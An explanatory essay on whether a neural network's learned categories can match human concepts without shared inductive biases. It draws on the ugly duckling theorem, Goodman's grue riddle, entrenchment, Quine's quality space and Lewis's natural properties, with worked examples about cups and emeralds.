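# Can an AI's learned concepts match human categories without shared inductive biases?

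## What would it mean for an AI's concepts to match ours?

People sort things into categories such as cups, wolves and games. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, also learns to sort things. Training adjusts a large set of numbers inside the network until its outputs fit a collection of photographs or text. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers ask how closely a network's categories can match people's when the two are built so differently, and what networks and people would need to have in common for this to happen.

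Suppose a person and a network each study ten thousand photographs labeled "cup" or "not a cup". Every cup is a mug with a handle. The other photographs show plates, bottles, chairs and dogs, and nothing in them has a handle. Both learn to label every photograph correctly. Then they see a paper cone from a water cooler, which is new to both. The person calls it a cup because people drink from it, but the network labels it "not a cup" because it has no handle. Nobody could have detected this difference from their scores on the photographs, which were identical.

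### Concepts, categories and biases

A category is a set of things that a person or machine treats as belonging together. A concept is the internal state or rule that a person or network uses to sort things into a category and draw inferences about them. Someone with the concept of a cup can pick out cups and expects them to hold water. Theories of concepts differ widely, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), it is fairly uncontroversial that concepts are the building blocks of thought and that categorisation and inference depend on them.

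The extension of a predicate is the set of things to which it applies. The extension of "is a cup" is every cup, including those no one has photographed. Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, follows the logician Gottlob Frege in saying that a concept has two connected sides, the things it covers and the properties that determine what it covers. Sometimes the properties determine this very precisely. Hampton once sat on a London jury in a case of receiving stolen goods, and the judge listed three conditions for guilt: the accused had the property, someone had stolen it earlier, and the accused knew it was stolen.

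"Cup" comes with no such list. *Cups and glasses* (published online 2008), a study of how children learn the two words, starts from the observation that the boundaries of many everyday categories are vague. Its hypothesis was that children at first draw a sharp line using one or two visible features, and only later learn that the line is blurred. (The network with its handle rule is in roughly the position of the younger child.)

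A vague boundary also means that a perfect match is the wrong standard. People disagree about tall handleless beakers, and their concepts differ in larger ways too. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) give the example of young children, who watch someone pour equal amounts of liquid into a short glass and a tall one and still believe that the tall one contains more. Some human categories also change by official decision. Hampton notes that astronomers voted in 2006 to redefine "planet" in a way that excluded Pluto. Rane and colleagues propose a sensible target, which is that talking with an AI system should work as well as talking with another person.

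The person and the network in the cup case differ in their inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits its data equally well. The definition goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell in 1980. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and DesJardins, 1995) illustrates it with a learner that has to work out which toy blocks stay put on a table. The learner sees a small blue cube stay put and a small red sphere roll off. If it favours size and colour, it may conclude that small blue blocks are stable. If it uses only shape, it may conclude that cubes are stable. Both conclusions fit what it has seen, but they lead to opposite predictions about a small blue sphere.

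A prior is an inductive bias expressed as probabilities assigned to hypotheses before seeing the data. *Inductive bias*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, uses the sunrise as its example. A billion past sunrises are logically compatible with the sun not rising tomorrow, so anyone who expects it to rise has assigned more probability to some futures than to others.

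The cup case works the same way, and a few invented numbers show how little the photographs did. Say there are only two hypotheses: "cups are things made for drinking from" and "cups are things with handles". The person starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of drinking. The network starts with odds of 1 to 4. By Bayes' rule, each labelled photograph multiplies a learner's odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses gave to that label. Both hypotheses predict every label in the collection perfectly, so the ratio is 1 each time, and ten thousand multiplications by 1 leave the odds where they began. Faced with the paper cone, the person is 90% confident that it is a cup and the network 20%. A single labelled photograph of a paper cone would have ruled out the handle hypothesis for both. (Real networks do not usually hold a list of hypotheses with numbers beside them. The prior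 is a way of writing down a preference that sits somewhere in the system.)

### Three kinds of match

The claim that an AI "has the human concept" of something could mean that it sorts familiar cases as people do, treats the same things as similar, or extends the concept to new cases in the same way.

Agreement on familiar cases is the easiest kind to get and the weakest evidence that concepts match. Rane and colleagues cite an image classifier that had learned to identify wolves by the snow in the background. Such a system can do well as long as the wolves are pictured in snow. Ordinary photographs contain many such correlations. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, warn that shape and texture coincide so reliably in natural photos that a person could rely on one and a network on the other without anybody noticing.

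A system's similarity structure is the pattern of which things it treats as similar and which as different. A network turns each input into a representation, a pattern of activity that can be written as a list of numbers, and brains produce patterns of activity too. Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems' similarity structures agree. Researchers can estimate it by, for instance, asking which of three objects is least like the other two. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) gives the example of an alchemist and a chemist, who lack this alignment because they represent the world in fundamentally different ways, even though both can handle the same substances.

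How such a structure arises is easiest to see in a formula that Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, gives for comparing two objects a and b on n properties:

distance(a, b) = w₁·|x₁(a) − x₁(b)| + … + wₙ·|xₙ(a) − xₙ(b)|

Each x is an object's value on one property, and each w is the weight of that property. Giving some properties more weight than others is called predicate weighting. For example, objects might be compared on three yes-or-no properties: having a handle, being ceramic, and being made for drinking from. A mug has all three, the paper cone has only the last, and a ceramic milk jug has only the first two. If drinking has weight 5 and the others have weight 1, the mug is at distance 2 from the cone and 5 from the jug. If the handle has weight 5 and the others have weight 1, the mug is at distance 6 from the cone and 1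 from the jug. Changing only the weights changes the mug's nearest neighbour from the cone to the jug.

Two learners can also agree on new cases, meaning that their concepts apply to the same things beyond the examples they learned from. This kind of agreement matters most in practice because people want to use AI systems on things that were not in the training data. Rane and colleagues give the example of a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian. On their account, the car's system had no concept of someone crossing the street away from a crosswalk.

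The cup case shows that two learners can agree on familiar cases and still disagree on new ones. Shared similarity structure is a better guide, but it doesn't guarantee agreement either. Two learners could both put the cone at distance 2 from the mug, while one counts anything within 3 of a mug as a cup and the other counts only things within 1. Muttenthaler and colleagues stress that similar representations do not ensure similar outputs, and that two systems can give the same outputs with different representations. They still expect representations and outputs to be linked, because a system's early representations limit what it learns later.

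Two learners can apply a concept to exactly the same things and still differ in what they infer from it. Hampton's example is a person who identifies snakes without error but believes that they are slimy. Some philosophers would say that this person has the right concept and a false belief, and others that the concept itself is wrong. Comparisons of people with machines should therefore look at more than scores. *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (2026), which compares children with neural networks, recommends changing the task in controlled ways and checking whether both learners' successes and failures shift in the same pattern. A shared pattern is better evidence than a matching average that they succeed for the same reasons.

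No such test could settle a more radical worry, raised by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. He imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "temporal stage of a rabbit", and Quine argued that all of these fit any behaviour the linguist could observe. Rane and colleagues take this as a reason to look for shared conceptual structure behind shared words. But the cup case is less extreme than Quine's, because the drinking rule and the handle rule classify a paper cone differently.

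### Where a bias can sit

A preference for handles over drinking, or the other way round, can come from several places:

- The architecture, meaning the way a network's parts connect. Some image networks apply the same pattern detector at every position in a picture, so they are inclined to treat a cup on the left like a cup on the right before they have processed a single photograph.
- The objective, the score that training tries to improve. Training a network to name objects allows it to discard the colour of a mug. Training it to redraw the photograph does not.
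- The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's numbers. Many settings may fit the data perfectly, and the optimiser arrives at one of them. Gordon and DesJardins call a preference of this sort procedural, as opposed to a representational bias, which fixes what hypotheses the learner can express at all.
- The choice of data. Somebody decided to photograph mugs, the right way up and at arm's length, and did not photograph the glaze through a microscope.
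- The labels. People who put "cup" on mugs and teacups and "jug" on jugs have handed over part of the human boundary along with the pictures.
- Language. A network that learns from text meets "cup" in sentences that people wrote, near "tea" and "drink".
- Evolved perception. This one belongs to the human side. Human eyes respond to a narrow band of light, and the brain has to run on a limited supply of energy, which may affect how it represents things.

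A shared bias is a preference that two learners have in common, whatever its source. A network can acquire a human preference from the photographs that people chose to take, just as it can from its architecture. For a single learner, it is fair to object that data and labels are evidence rather than bias, but that objection matters less when the question is what two learners share.

The phrase "without shared biases" is ambiguous unless we specify which sources of bias are shared. A network trained on photographs with human labels may have an architecture nothing like a brain, but it still shares people's labels and their choice of what to photograph. Without the labels, it would still have the photographs. If it were trained instead on unlabeled video from a camera on a drifting buoy, little human selection would remain, apart from the choice of a camera that records the light people see.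 If the first network developed human-like categories, that would show that a shared architecture is unnecessary, but it would give us almost no information about a learner whose training involved no human choices.

### The disputed argument

The case for expecting alien categories from an AI runs as follows:

1. Judging things more or less similar requires a weighting of their properties.
2. Generalising from observed cases to new ones requires an inductive bias.
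3. The data do not supply the weighting or the bias.
4. So an AI with a different weighting and a different bias will form different categories from ours.

Step 1 draws on the ugly duckling theorem: any two distinct things share as many properties as any other two if every possible property counts equally. Step 2 draws on the no-free-lunch theorems, which Gordon and DesJardins summarise as showing that no learner beats another when performance is averaged evenly over all possible problems. Step 3 draws on an example from a contributor to *unnatural categories are optimized for deception*, a LessWrong discussion. Dolphins group with fish on some features and with other mammals on others, and which features to use depends on what one wants to predict.

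The dispute is over step 4. The first three steps show, at most, that every learner needs some bias. They don't show that a learner needs the same bias as ours to end up with our categories, which the conclusion requires. In the example with invented odds, the first person started at 9 to 1 in favour of drinking. A second person who started at 3 to 2 has a different prior and still calls the paper cone a cup. One labelled photograph of a cone would also have been enough to switch the network to the drinking hypothesis, whatever its starting odds, provided that it gave that hypothesis some probability to begin with.

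Step 4 is much easier to defend if it claims only that an AI with a different bias is not guaranteed to share our categories. The cup case is enough to show that. The strong version claims that the AI's categories will not match ours. Its defenders can argue that countless rules fit the same ten thousand photographs but classify the next object differently, so agreement between learners with different biases would be a remarkable coincidence. That would be true if the learners had nothing else in common, but they may also share a world in which some properties really do occur together. Whether that is enough to make their categories match is largely an empirical question.

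## Are any two things more alike than any other two?

In 1969 Satosi Watanabe, who worked on the theory of pattern recognition, proved that if every possible property counts, and all of them count equally, then any two distinct things have exactly as many properties in common as any other two. Counting shared properties this way therefore cannot support even the seemingly obvious judgement that two ducklings are more alike than a duckling and a swan. Watanabe called this result the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story. Step 1 of the argument for alien categories depends on it.

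### Counting every class

The simplest version treats a property as just the class of things that have it. Each of n objects can be either in or out of a class, so there are 2^n possible classes, including the class of everything and the empty class. For any two objects, 2^(n−2) of these classes contain both, because each of the other n − 2 objects can still be in or out. The proof uses no facts about the two objects, so the number is the same for every pair.

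With two ducklings, A and B, and a young swan, S, there are eight classes. Suppose that A hatched first, B second and S last. Then an ordinary English description fits each class:

| Members | A description that fits exactly these | Pairs that share it |
|---|---|---|
| none | is a teapot | none |
| A | hatched first | none |
| B | hatched second | none |
| S | is a swan | none |
| A, B | is a duckling | A and B |
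| A, S | hatched first or last | A and S |
| B, S | did not hatch first | B and S |
| A, B, S | is a bird | all three pairs |

Each pair shares two classes, as the formula predicts (2^(3−2) = 2). "Is a duckling" groups the ducklings together, and "did not hatch first" groups B with the swan. Hardly anyone would sort birds by the second description, but the count gives no basis for excluding it.

Starting from a list of features doesn't settle which things are more alike. The earlier example used three yes-or-no features to describe the mug, the paper cone and the milk jug: having a handle, being ceramic and being made for drinking from. On that list the mug differs from the jug in one feature and from the cone in two, so the jug looks closer. But anyone can build further features out of these, such as "has a handle or is not ceramic". Such a rule is called a Boolean function, and it gives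 a yes or a no for every possible combination of the original features. With k features there are 2^k combinations and therefore 2^(2^k) Boolean functions, so the three features here give 8 combinations and 256 functions.

Any two items that differ on at least one of the original features differ on exactly half of these functions. For the mug and the jug, we can sort the 256 functions into pairs that give the same answer for every combination of features except the jug's, where one gives yes and the other no. Whatever answer a pair gives for the mug, exactly one of its functions gives the same answer for the jug. So the mug and the jug agree on 128 functions and differ on 128. The same pairing works for the mug and the cone, so when all the functions are counted, the jug is no more like the mug than the cone is.

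Designers of recognition systems face a mild form of this problem, according to the pattern-recognition blog 37steps. A designer who suspects that the features are the wrong ones considers adding combinations of them. There are so many combinations that a classifier using them all would fit noise, so the designer returns to the original list, perhaps with a few additions. This favors whatever features happened to be on the list, so the list acts as a weighting even if nobody intended it to. In the cup case, using only the three original features gives full weight to 3 of the 256 functions and no weight to the other 253.

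### Adding weights

Suppose that each class has a weight w, and that the similarity of two birds is the total weight of the classes they share. Then:

similarity(A, B) = w(AB) + w(ABS)

similarity(A, S) = w(AS) + w(ABS)

similarity(B, S) = w(BS) + w(ABS)

The weight of "is a bird" appears in all three lines and the weights of the one-member classes appear in none, so the order depends only on the weights of the two-member classes. If "is a duckling" has weight 5 and everything else has weight 1, the two ducklings score 6 and the other pairs score 2. If "hatched first or last" has weight 5 instead, duckling A and the swan become the closest pair.

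The same method works for any number of objects. If all the weight goes on two-member classes, the similarity of any two objects is the weight of the class containing only those two. Every pattern of similarities therefore results from some weighting. Saying that people see ducklings as alike because people weight properties thus explains very little. The explanation has to include what the weights are and where they come from.

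### Can the conclusion be avoided without weights?

That everything resembles everything else equally is very hard to believe, so something in the argument has to go. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, sets it out as three premises:

1. Any two things that differ jointly satisfy a fixed number of predicates. The same number apply only to the first, and the same number again only to the second.
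2. Every possible predicate stands for a property.
3. How much two things resemble each other depends only on how many properties they share and how many they don't.

For illustration, Blumson measures the resemblance between two things as the number of properties they share divided by the number that at least one of them has. A die can land in six ways, so there are 2^6 = 64 predicates about how it lands, if predicates that must apply to the same outcomes count as one. A roll of two and a roll of three share 16 of these. Another 16 apply only to the two and 16 only to the three, so the resemblance is 16/48, or one third. Any two different rolls resemble each other to this degree. By the same reasoning, a raven resembles a writing desk as much as it resembles a magpie.

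(This measure also takes account of properties that the two things don't share, so with weights added the one-member classes matter too. If "is a swan" has weight 4 and the other non-empty classes have weight 1, the ducklings resemble each other to degree 2/6, but each resembles the swan only to degree 2/9.)

Any two things have infinitely many properties in common. In *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence*, Murphy and Medin (1985) listed some that plums and lawnmowers share: both weigh less than 10,000 kg, both weigh less than 10,001 kg, neither existed ten million years ago, neither can hear well, and people can drop either of them. The differences are also endless, so Murphy and Medin concluded that how alike two things are depends on which attributes someone counts as relevant. The proportion of shared properties is undefined when the counts are infinite, so the paradox that any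 two things are as alike as any other two may seem to be only a mathematical mistake.

Extending the theorem to infinitely many predicates requires two extra assumptions. The first is that for any set of predicates, even an infinite one, there is a single predicate equivalent to joining them all with "or", and another equivalent to joining them all with "and". The second is that "and" distributes over an infinite "or" as it does over a finite one. A critic could object to the first assumption on the grounds that nobody can finish saying an infinitely long predicate. Blumson replies that nobody has to, since the two words "is prime" are equivalent to "is two or is three or is five" and so on. I think the die example is a better reply, because it has only 64 predicates, so the argument reaches the absurd conclusion without either assumption.

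Another reply is that some predicates on Watanabe's list, such as "red or not square", perhaps stand for no genuine property. Philosophers call a theory of properties sparse if it lets only some predicates stand for properties. Blumson considers several such theories, and each fails in one of two ways. Suppose that a predicate stands for a property only if something satisfies it, which excludes "is faster than light". This removes only predicates that no bird satisfied, so the shared counts stay the same and the answer is still one third. At the other extreme, suppose that only the most specific predicates, such as "lands two" for the die, stand for properties. Then each thing has exactly one property, and things that differ share none, so they resemble each other to degree zero.

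The philosopher David Armstrong's influential theory lies between these extremes. He rejected negative properties ("not red") and disjunctive ones ("red or square"), but accepted "red and square" as long as something is both. Blumson uses a 1986 proof by John Bacon to show that, under these rules, any two properties of the same thing are identical. Suppose red and square are properties and some tile has both. Then "red and square" is a property too. But being red is equivalent to being either red or red-and-square, which makes red a disjunction of two properties. The theory forbids disjunctions of distinct properties, so red and red-and-square must be the same property. By the same reasoning, square is also the same property as red-and-square, so red and square are identical. Each thing therefore has only one property, and the resemblance between different things is zero again.

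Bacon's proof relies on treating equivalent predicates as the same predicate. Armstrong accepted this, and there is good reason to do so when measuring resemblance, because otherwise having three angles and having three sides would count as two similarities between triangles.

Blumson doesn't claim to have ruled out every sparse theory. Someone could list approved properties without a logical rule for choosing them. The philosopher David Lewis thought that physics has such a list, which includes charge, mass and spin, but spin doesn't explain why cups resemble one another. A hand-picked list has the same effect as assigning approved properties a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0, so weighting can do whatever a sparse theory can.

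So Blumson keeps the full range of properties, gives up the third premise and lets some properties count for more than others. Lewis thought the weights were objective and measured how natural a property is. They could instead measure how important a property is to somebody. Blumson leaves this open and asks what a sensible weighting would look like. "Red and square" should weigh at least as much as "red", and "red or square" should weigh no more than "red", because things that are both red and square have more in common than things that are merely one or the other.

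One way to weight properties is modelled on probability. Each property has a peculiarity between 0 and 1, and its weight is 1 minus its peculiarity. The peculiarities of incompatible properties add up as probabilities do. This model handles "and" and "or" correctly but fails for colours. If red, orange, yellow and purple each have peculiarity 0.1, then "red or orange" and "yellow or purple" both have peculiarity 0.2 and weight 0.8, even though red looks more like orange than yellow looks like purple. To fix this, Blumson requires only that the peculiarity of an "or" property be at least the sum of the peculiarities of its parts. "Red or orange" could then stay at 0.2 while "yellow or purple" rises to 0.6.

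The repair allows the right answer, but logic alone can't establish that orange is closer to red than purple is to yellow. That information has to come from somewhere else, such as the physics of light or the way human eyes work. Infinity is also a problem again. A two-kilogram object should resemble a three-kilogram object more than a ten-kilogram one, so a property like "weighs between one and four kilograms" needs some positive weight. Infinitely many narrower properties, such as "weighs between one and three and a half kilograms", then need at least as much, and the total is infinite. Blumson concedes this and notes that rival theories also have difficulties with infinity.

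### Importance depends on who is comparing

The best-known sceptic here, Goodman (2020), gives the class version of the counting argument in *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, the French translation of his 1972 essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity*. He considers weighting shared properties by importance, but objects that importance changes with context and interests, often very quickly. In his example, a bystander at an airport may notice the shape, colour and material of the suitcases, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about where they are going and who owns them. Which suitcases are most alike therefore depends on who is comparing them and when.

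He makes the same point with three glasses. The first two hold a colourless liquid and the third a bright red one, so the first two look most alike. But the first holds water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water with vegetable dye, so to a thirsty person the first and third are most alike.

Goodman argues that the word "similar" becomes superfluous once a speaker says in what respect two things are similar. Someone who says that two things are similar in both being red could just say that both are red. Motion is different, because a statement that something is moving still needs the word "moving" after the speaker says relative to what. Goodman adds that the future will certainly resemble the past in some way, but this doesn't help us predict it unless we know in which way. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) covers both the ugly duckling and Goodman's puzzle about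 emeralds and the invented colour "grue" with a single theorem.

Another of the seven strictures bears directly on representational alignment, because it implies that two learners could agree on the similarity of every pair of things and still differ about what the members of a group have in common. In one set of three discs, each disc has two colours: one is red and blue, another is blue and yellow, and the last is yellow and red. Every two discs share a colour, but no colour is common to all three. In another set, the discs are red and green, red and white, and red and black. Every two again share exactly one colour, but all three share red. Someone who knew only how similar each pair was could not tell the two sets apart, even though only the second forms a natural category ("partly red").

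Goodman was also wary of laboratory measurements of similarity. Middle C is closer in frequency to the D next to it than to the C an octave higher, but it doesn't clearly sound more like the D. Psychologists can produce orderly maps of qualities such as pitch by asking people to compare them in pairs. Goodman thought these experiments create a measure of similarity rather than reveal one that already existed. That seems too strong if the maps also predict what people do outside the laboratory, but it is a reasonable worry about any study that compares a network with people on a single task.

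### How people settle on a respect

Psychologists had more at stake than philosophers, since many of their theories of learning and categorisation rely on similarity. In *Respects for Similarity* (1993), Medin, Goldstone and Gentner accept much of the criticism. People judge a snake and a raccoon to be much more alike when someone mentions pets first. Physics novices group problems by surface features, while experts group them by the underlying principle. When asked why a cloud is like a sponge, a typical five-year-old says that both are round and fluffy, while a typical adult says that both hold water and release it later.

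Similarity judgments also depend on the alternatives available. The psychologist Amos Tversky asked people which country was most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Tversky argued that people give more weight to properties that divide the options into groups. Poland and Hungary were communist at the time, so the first set drew attention to political systems, while the presence of both Sweden and Norway in the second drew attention to geography.

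No fixed set of weights can reproduce this reversal, because with fixed weights the third option doesn't affect whether Sweden or Hungary is closer to Austria. A network whose weights match human judgements in one context may therefore fail to match them in another, even if researchers have reweighted its features to fit people's answers.

Medin and colleagues nevertheless think that similarity can still be a useful scientific idea, because comparing two things helps determine the respects in which people compare them. In their first experiment, 24 students listed what pairs of drawings had in common and how they differed. Some of the drawings were ambiguous. One had either three prongs or four, depending on whether the rightmost bump counted as a prong. Half the students saw it beside a drawing with three clear prongs, and half saw it beside one with four. On average, 15.75 descriptions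 of each ambiguous drawing fitted the drawing beside it, and 4.86 fitted the alternative. This suggests that the students were reading features into a drawing from the one they compared it with.

In another of their experiments, students rated the similarity of words on a scale from 1 to 9. The rating for black and white was 2.2 when students saw only that pair and 4.0 when they also saw red, presumably because red reminded them that black and white are both colours without hue. Students rated "sunrise" as more similar to "sunbeam" than to "sunset" when they saw the pairs separately (5.2 against 4.6), but as more similar to "sunset" when they saw all three words together (6.4 against 5.1).

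Their explanation treats comparison as a process in which a person recalls only a small part of what they know about each thing, then checks whether what they recalled about one also holds of the other. When the researchers informally asked people to list properties of candy bars, nobody mentioned that cinemas sell them, but this was by far the most common answer when people compared candy bars with popcorn. People also line up the parts of the two things, and a shared feature counts for more if it belongs to parts that correspond. In one study, people saw a picture of a woman receiving something and another of a woman giving something to a squirrel. Those who first judged the pictures' similarity were far more likely to match the first woman with the squirrel, since both are recipients.

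This gives Medin and colleagues an answer to the charge that "similar" is superfluous. Someone who knows only that quaggas are similar to zebras will probably guess that quaggas have hooves and be less sure that they have stripes. (They offer this as an intuition, without data.) Calling two things similar without saying how can leave room for shared properties that nobody has found yet, which "both are striped" does not. They say Goodman compared similarity to a chameleon, and they prefer the image of two chameleons yoked together, each limiting what the other can do.

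The experiments support the claim that human similarity judgements vary in orderly ways. Nearly all of them used direct judgements of similarity, however, and the paper acknowledges that they don't yet provide a model that could predict the weights for an arbitrary pair of things. People agree fairly well in their similarity ratings, but the paper notes that a critic could attribute this to a "hidden contract" in which experimenters and participants find the same features natural, so the experiments never test the alternatives. This possibility matters more for machines than for people because a network may not rely on the same features.

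### Whose weights, and are they arbitrary?

The theorem shows that a learner needs some weighting, but not that it needs ours. In the example of the three birds, the ducklings are the closest pair whenever "is a duckling" has more weight than each of "hatched first or last" and "did not hatch first". Weights of 5, 1 and 1 do this, and so do 9, 8 and 2, even though the second set gives hatching order a lot of weight. The weights affect how much each fact counts towards similarity, but they don't change the facts themselves, such as which bird hatched first.

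The theorem also does not imply that the choice of weights is arbitrary. *Second-Order Induction* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) studies agents who make predictions from similar past cases and also learn from those cases how much each attribute matters. With many observations and few relevant variables, the data determine one best measure of similarity, so rational agents with the same observations are likely to make the same predictions. With many variables relative to observations, several measures usually fit equally well, and finding the best one is computationally hard. The photographs of mugs are a simple example of data that can't determine the weights, because handles and drinking went together in every photograph.

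Learning the weights in this way still requires a list of attributes to weigh. Three yes-or-no features generate 256 Boolean functions, and ten generate more than 10^308. A learner that treated all of these as candidate attributes would always have far more variables than observations. It can learn the weights from experience only if something has already shortened the list.

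## Why does past evidence not settle which categories to extend?

Even if the list of properties has been shortened to a manageable number, a learner still has to decide which of them to extend to things it hasn't met yet. In his 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman argued that no amount of past evidence can settle this. He called the problem the new riddle of induction. David Hume had asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past at all. Goodman asked why people expect the past to continue in some respects and not in others that fit the evidence equally well.

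A predicate is projectible if we are entitled to extend it from observed cases to unobserved ones. "Conducts electricity" is projectible for copper, because finding that one piece conducts gives us reason to expect that the next piece will too. "Is a third son" is not projectible for men in a room, since one man's being a third son is no reason to think that the man beside him is. Goodman invented a predicate that is just as obviously not projectible, but it is very hard to say why.

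### Green and grue

Pick a future date t, say 1 January 2036.

- A thing is *grue* if and only if either someone examines it before t and it is green, or nobody examines it before t and it is blue.
- A thing is *bleen* if and only if either someone examines it before t and it is blue, or nobody examines it before t and it is green.

An emerald that a jeweller examined last year is grue, because it is green. An emerald that stays in the ground until 2040 is grue only if it is blue. No stone has to change colour. (Some writers use a version in which things do change colour at t, and much the same riddle arises.)

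Every emerald examined so far is green and, since t is still in the future, also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore have the same number of observed instances and no counterexamples. Yet they make conflicting predictions about every emerald dug up after t.

By Bayes' rule, the emeralds leave the odds where they began, just as the photographs of mugs did. Let E be the observation that all n emeralds examined before t were green. Then:

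P(all green | E) / P(all grue | E) = [P(E | all green) / P(E | all grue)] × [P(all green) / P(all grue)]

Both hypotheses give probability 1 to each of the n stones being green, as long as they agree on which stones people dig up. The first ratio on the right is therefore 1, and the ratio of the posteriors equals the ratio of the priors. Anyone could have settled the question about the mugs by fetching a paper cone, but the test here requires an emerald from after t, which nobody can get yet.

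Waiting until 2036 would refute this version of grue, but there is another version for every later date. Suppose a learner gives probability 1/2 to "all emeralds are green", 1/4 to the version of grue whose date is one year away, 1/8 to the version two years away, and so on. Five years of green emeralds refute the first five versions and raise the probability of green to 32/33. But the odds of green against the sixth version are still 64 to 1, as they were at the start. The learner's confidence that next year's emeralds will be green therefore depends on how little probability it gave the sixth version before seeing any emeralds.

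### Which language is the complicated one?

The usual first reaction is that grue is a trick. Its definition mentions a date, and it glues two colours together with an "or". Goodman's reply was that this depends on which words one starts with:

| | Examined before t | Not examined before t |
|---|---|---|
| grue means | green | blue |
| bleen means | blue | green |
| green means | grue | bleen |
| blue means | bleen | grue |

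People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to explain "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen". Because that definition contains a date and an "or", they would find "all emeralds are green" more complicated than "all emeralds are grue". An appeal to simplicity therefore doesn't help unless we already have a way to choose which language to measure simplicity in.

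The problem extends beyond colours to any theory, as Scorzato (2025) shows in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*. If a theory has two laws, A = 0 and B = 0, we can define Ξ as A² + B² and write the whole theory as Ξ = 0. Some vocabulary reduces any theory to a single short equation, however many laws it has and however complicated they are, so counting hypotheses or symbols can't distinguish good theories from bad ones.

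The philosopher Richard Swinburne distinguishes green from grue by how we recognize them. A person can tell that a stone is green without knowing the date, but can't tell that it is grue without knowing when someone first examined it. This difference holds for human eyes and for any camera that responds to wavelength, but it doesn't follow from logic alone. Anyone who uses it to favor green over grue has conceded that it comes from how a learner senses the world.

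Norton objects to the claimed symmetry between green and grue. Swapping two colour words leaves the rest of science unchanged, and green and grue play different roles there, for example in optics or the chemistry of emeralds. To restore the symmetry, one must either imagine a world with almost no facts besides those about the emeralds or translate all of science into grue-like terms. Norton argues that in both cases the two hypotheses either describe the same physical facts or differ in a way that nobody could express, so an account of induction should not favour either.

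Norton's argument seems right, and it removes one worry about alien concepts. A machine that had translated absolutely everything into its own terms would expect the same emeralds as we do and describe them in different words. If it expects a stone of a different colour in 2040, it must differ from us in more than vocabulary. But the argument doesn't show that the record of past emeralds settles which categories to extend. In realistic cases background science settles that, and scientists arrived at that science by projecting some predicates and ignoring others.

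### Entrenchment

Goodman answered that although the stones don't favour "green", people are entitled to project it because they have successfully projected it many times before. He called a predicate with such a history entrenched. "Grue" is not entrenched, since nobody had used it to predict anything.

Scorzato first questions how to measure entrenchment. Someone has to decide when a past hypothesis counts as the same as a current one, and whether an experiment that a person can repeat at home thousands of times a day adds as much entrenchment as one at the particle physics laboratory CERN that took twenty years to prepare. His most damaging objection is that entrenchment gives the wrong answer even when it is easy to measure. An old theory with many patches is more entrenched than a simple new theory that needs none, yet scientists prefer the new one.

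Entrenchment would give a differently built learner our projectible predicates only if the learner inherited our history of using them to make predictions. On this account, a community that had always projected "grue" would be as entitled to its predictions as we are to ours. A network that learns from human text does inherit much of our history, because "green" is common in human writing and "grue" rarely appears outside philosophy. This would be a shared bias acquired through language, which a machine that learned only from its own sensors would lack.

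### Quine's quality space

Quine approached the problem through a puzzle about ravens. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A green leaf is an instance of the second sentence, yet looking at leaves seems a hopeless way to study ravens. Quine concluded that "raven" and "black" are projectible while "non-raven" and "non-black" are not, so the negation of a projectible predicate need not be projectible. *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987) classes this among the philosophical problems that successful AI must evade rather than solve.

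Quine explained projectibility by similarity. Two green emeralds look more alike to us than a green one and a blue one do, so after seeing green emeralds we expect the next to be green. People don't learn this sense of similarity from scratch. In a passage quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine calls it one of our "animal endowments" and says that natural selection presumably produced it, so far as it fits the regularities of nature. Creatures that grouped things badly made bad predictions and left fewer descendants. He adds that the sense of similarity changes as a person matures, and that science eventually replaces it with its own standards.

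Natural selection depends only on what has already happened. An ancestor whose sense of similarity matched green things examined before 2036 with blue things examined later would have picked the same fruit as its neighbours and had as many children, so selection could not have removed it for making bad predictions. A defender of Quine can answer that such an animal would have needed a way to track the date, which would have used up resources without ever helping it. This is a good answer, but it relies on a claim about which brains take fewer resources to build rather than on the success of past predictions.

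Quine's account also implies that a machine's categories can match ours to varying degrees. A machine doesn't inherit our innate spacing of qualities. It could develop a similar one if training rewards it for the kinds of predictions that benefited our ancestors and its sensors detect roughly what their eyes did, but there is no reason to expect this where the rewards differ.

### Natural properties

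Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, looked for the difference between green and grue in the world itself. He used "property" for any class of things, however miscellaneous. Properties in this sense "carve reality at the joints -- and everywhere else as well", so sharing them does not explain why some things are more alike than others. Lewis therefore singled out a minority of them as natural. Sharing a natural property makes things resemble each other, and natural properties are the ones relevant to what things can cause.

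Naturalness comes in degrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, Lewis places all perfectly natural properties equally at the top. "Metallic" is less natural than these but still reflects a close-knit family of more basic properties. Grue is much less natural than "metallic". Lewis also insists that people don't make a property natural by taking an interest in it.

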